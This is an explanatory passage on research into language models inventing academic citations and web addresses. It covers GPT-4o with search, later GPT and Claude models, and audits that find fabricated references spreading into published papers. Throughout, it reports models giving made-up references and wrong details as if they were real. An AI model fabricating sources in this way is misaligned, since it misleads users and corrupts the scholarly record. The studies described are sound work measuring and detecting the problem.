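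## The 2025 repeat with web search, and the response to the work

In April 2025 the economists gave their JEL-based prompts to a version of GPT-4o that could search the internet. At least a third of its references were not real, as they reported on Economist Writing Every Day and in a new working paper, "LLM Hallucination of Citations in Economics Persists with Web-Enabled Models".

The 2025 rate of invented citations, a third, is no better than GPT-3.5's in 2023 and looks worse than GPT-4's. This doesn't mean search did harm, because the post gives no 2025 rate for GPT-4o without search, and the model might have invented even more without it. The wording of the prompts also seems to have changed a little, although the post describes them as the same. The 2025 prompts included a request for "a separate list, with author, year in parentheses, and journal for each citation". Only the level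 3 example from 2023 included such a request, and asking for a list may itself raise the rate.

GPT-4o also cited websites such as Investopedia, which explains financial terms to the general public, although the prompt asked for published papers. Such pages are of little use in a literature review, and if the team counted them as real, real papers made up less than two thirds of the references. GPT-4o got the details of some non-journal sources wrong.

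### How a model that can search still gets references wrong

A model with web search can use text from web pages, but it can still complete a reference from its training data instead of copying it from a page.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how well models fill in the details of a paper they have been told to find. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The models ran a search for 97% of the references, but only 51% of the references were right in every detail. Of the individual details, 84% were correct, 10% were missing and under 2% were made up.

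The models got 93% of the details right for famous papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new to be in the training data. If the models had copied what they found, a paper's fame should have mattered much less. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the details from memory. They concede in a footnote that they can't observe this directly, because the companies don't reveal where each detail came from. Search engines may also be slow to index new papers, which would explain part of the gap.

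All of this concerns references that were partly wrong, because every request named a real paper. The economists asked open questions, so GPT-4o also had to choose which papers to cite, and it could choose one that didn't exist.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o did not always take its sources from the search results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. They classed an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this test, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses, though the test would also count real pages that had gone offline and that the archive had missed.

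A search version of GPT-4o invented 34 of its 387 citations (8.8%). None of the dead web addresses it cited had ever been archived. A system that copies addresses from a slightly outdated search index should cite some pages that used to exist, as Anthropic's models did, so GPT-4o probably made up some of the addresses itself.

Four of the ten systems' addresses in that study tell less than the headline comparison suggests.

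These four are OpenAI's search models, including GPT-4o's, and each cited only about 300 to 400 addresses, so their rates are rough. In the headline result, deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for ordinary search models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, fewer than most of the ordinary search models.

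Search can also turn up invented references that somebody has already published. Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even when it can't find the work itself. So an invented reference can acquire an entry and a citation count, and then look genuine to a person or a model that searches for it.

### Buchanan's forecasts

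In an April 2023 post on Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan had expected the problem of invented citations to go away "any day". In a university news item by Paglioni that December, Buchanan still thought ChatGPT would "clean up its own mess on this particular issue quickly", because the errors are so easy to catch.

Buchanan did not extend this forecast to hallucination in general. In the post about the published article, Buchanan accepted that language models might one day make fewer errors than people, but expected them to keep making different kinds of errors. For example, a human research assistant would not cite works that don't exist, and a language model acting as a doctor will make mistakes that no human doctor would.

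The 2025 result shows that the forecast of a quick fix was wrong, at least for GPT-4o, though the reasoning behind it was better than the timing. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing web addresses, the share of dead ones in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Access to the tool was not enough by itself, since the much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that had failed them.

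A tool like this can't check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is closer to the general problem Buchanan expected to remain.

### Whether GPT-4o was too weak a model to test

A user of X objected that the new working paper "only tested 4o", a model the user thought was so bad that they almost never used it. Buchanan replied in *Hallucination as a User Error*, on Economist Writing Every Day, predicting that people would come to blame hallucinations on whoever used the model, who should have picked a better one, written a better prompt or known not to give a language model that task. Buchanan added that language models describe the literature that "ought to exist as opposed to what does exist".

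This is a prediction about blame, and it doesn't address whether a better model would have done better. It also fits the 2025 test poorly, because someone who wants real papers and turns on web search has chosen a sensible tool. The objection also has a weakness, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, so the result was relevant to ordinary users even if experts had moved on.

Testing the objection requires giving an older and a newer model the same questions and checking their references by the same rule. Two studies of models without web search allow this comparison. Naser checked 69,557 references from ten models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply the missing reference.

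| Test | Older model | Newer model | Failed the check, older | Failed the check, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naser, strict match | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | 45.3% | 11.4% |
| Naser, looser match | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Topaz and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | 52.9% | 24.2% |

The newer model did better each time, as the objection implies, but how much better depends on the matching rule. Under the strict match, Naser classed a reference as hallucinated unless its title, authors and year closely fitted a database record. The looser match also accepted near misses, and when Naser had 75 of these checked, 71 were real papers. The looser rates are therefore probably nearer to the true share of invented references. Across all ten models, they range from 9% to 24%, compared with 11% to 57% under the strict match. Naser left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and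 Claude Opus, so these rates don't describe the best systems of the time.

The failures in the last row include occasional refusals and real papers for which the model gave no working identification number. The questions were also unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues had removed was itself a published invention, so there may have been no real paper that fitted.

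GPT-5.5 did better on an easier task. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave the model the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers from leading journals and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. They could not match 12.4% of the references to any record when the model ran at low reasoning effort, and 6.8% when it ran at high effort. Some of the unmatched works may exist, so the share of invented references could be lower.

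These rates are far below a third, even though GPT-5.5 didn't have search. The objection is therefore right that the 2025 result is weak evidence about stronger models. But such models still invent references. The five models from 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested invented 35% between them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, but only because it declined to answer about half the time. It invented 21% of the references it did give.

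Even GPT-4o's rate may depend partly on the rule used to check citations, which the 2025 post doesn't give either. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini on literature reviews. The three systems invented few references but gave wrong details for 408 real papers, and a stricter checker might have counted some of those references as invented.

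### Readers, reporters and other researchers

The January 2023 post about ChatGPT citing papers that do not exist was among the most visited of the year on Economist Writing Every Day. The Wall Street Journal covered the work before the team added GPT-4, so its coverage included only GPT-3.5.

In a later post on Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan reported often presenting the study in talks about AI and always ending with evidence of how good ChatGPT can be, so that the audience gets the right impression of where the technology is heading.

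Other researchers cite the study less than they cite Walters and Wilder. Naser reports its rate for GPT-3.5 and its finding on specialised prompts, but leaves out GPT-4. Rao and Callison-Burch take their starting figures from Walters and Wilder, and Topaz and colleagues cite Walters and Wilder along with two early medical counts. One likely reason is that Walters and Wilder covered many subjects and separated invented references from partly wrong ones, which makes their numbers easier to compare with later results.

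### An experiment on who checks

The effect of invented references depends largely on whether readers check them. Buchanan and Hickman studied a broader version of this question in an experiment published in 2024 in the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics. Participants read paragraphs by people and by ChatGPT, rated their accuracy and could pay for a fact-check. Some participants saw a label showing whether a person or ChatGPT had written the paragraph, and others had to guess.

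*Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements*, an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised controlled trials, reports in its abstract that participants without labels put more trust in statements they believed a person had written. Participants with labels were equally sceptical of both kinds of author and bought more fact-checks.

Buchanan (2023), in *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN*, explains that the labels made people less confident in their own ability to judge accuracy, whichever author they trusted more. *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) connects this to a possible European rule requiring labels on AI-written text. The experiment suggests that such a rule could encourage readers to check the text, even if it didn't make them trust ChatGPT less than a human author.

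### Invented references in published papers

Many authors evidently don't check their references. In a separate audit, Topaz's group found that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate in 2023 was one in 2,828.

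Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented citations in 111 million references from preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and journal articles in PubMed Central. They searched for each cited title and calculated the share they could not find. Some titles had always been missing because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. The method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

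The excess in August 2025 was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% on SSRN, where the economists had posted their own working papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated from these trends that papers from 2025 in the four collections contain 146,932 invented references. This estimate is less precise than it looks, because their data stop in August and they assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year.

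In other respects the estimate is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. They also accepted a title they could not find if several other papers cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

The rise was steepest from mid-2024, while newer models were getting better at citing. Both can happen because the total also depends on how many authors ask models for references and don't look them up. Reviewers also miss most unmatched references. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their unmatched references remained.

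In 2023, Buchanan and Shapoval warned of a spiral in which invented references enter the literature and later models learn from them. Zhao and colleagues found clear signs that the first step is happening, including a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that do not exist. There is less evidence of the second. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 published passages that had contained invented references, the models almost never reproduced those references and usually made up new ones.
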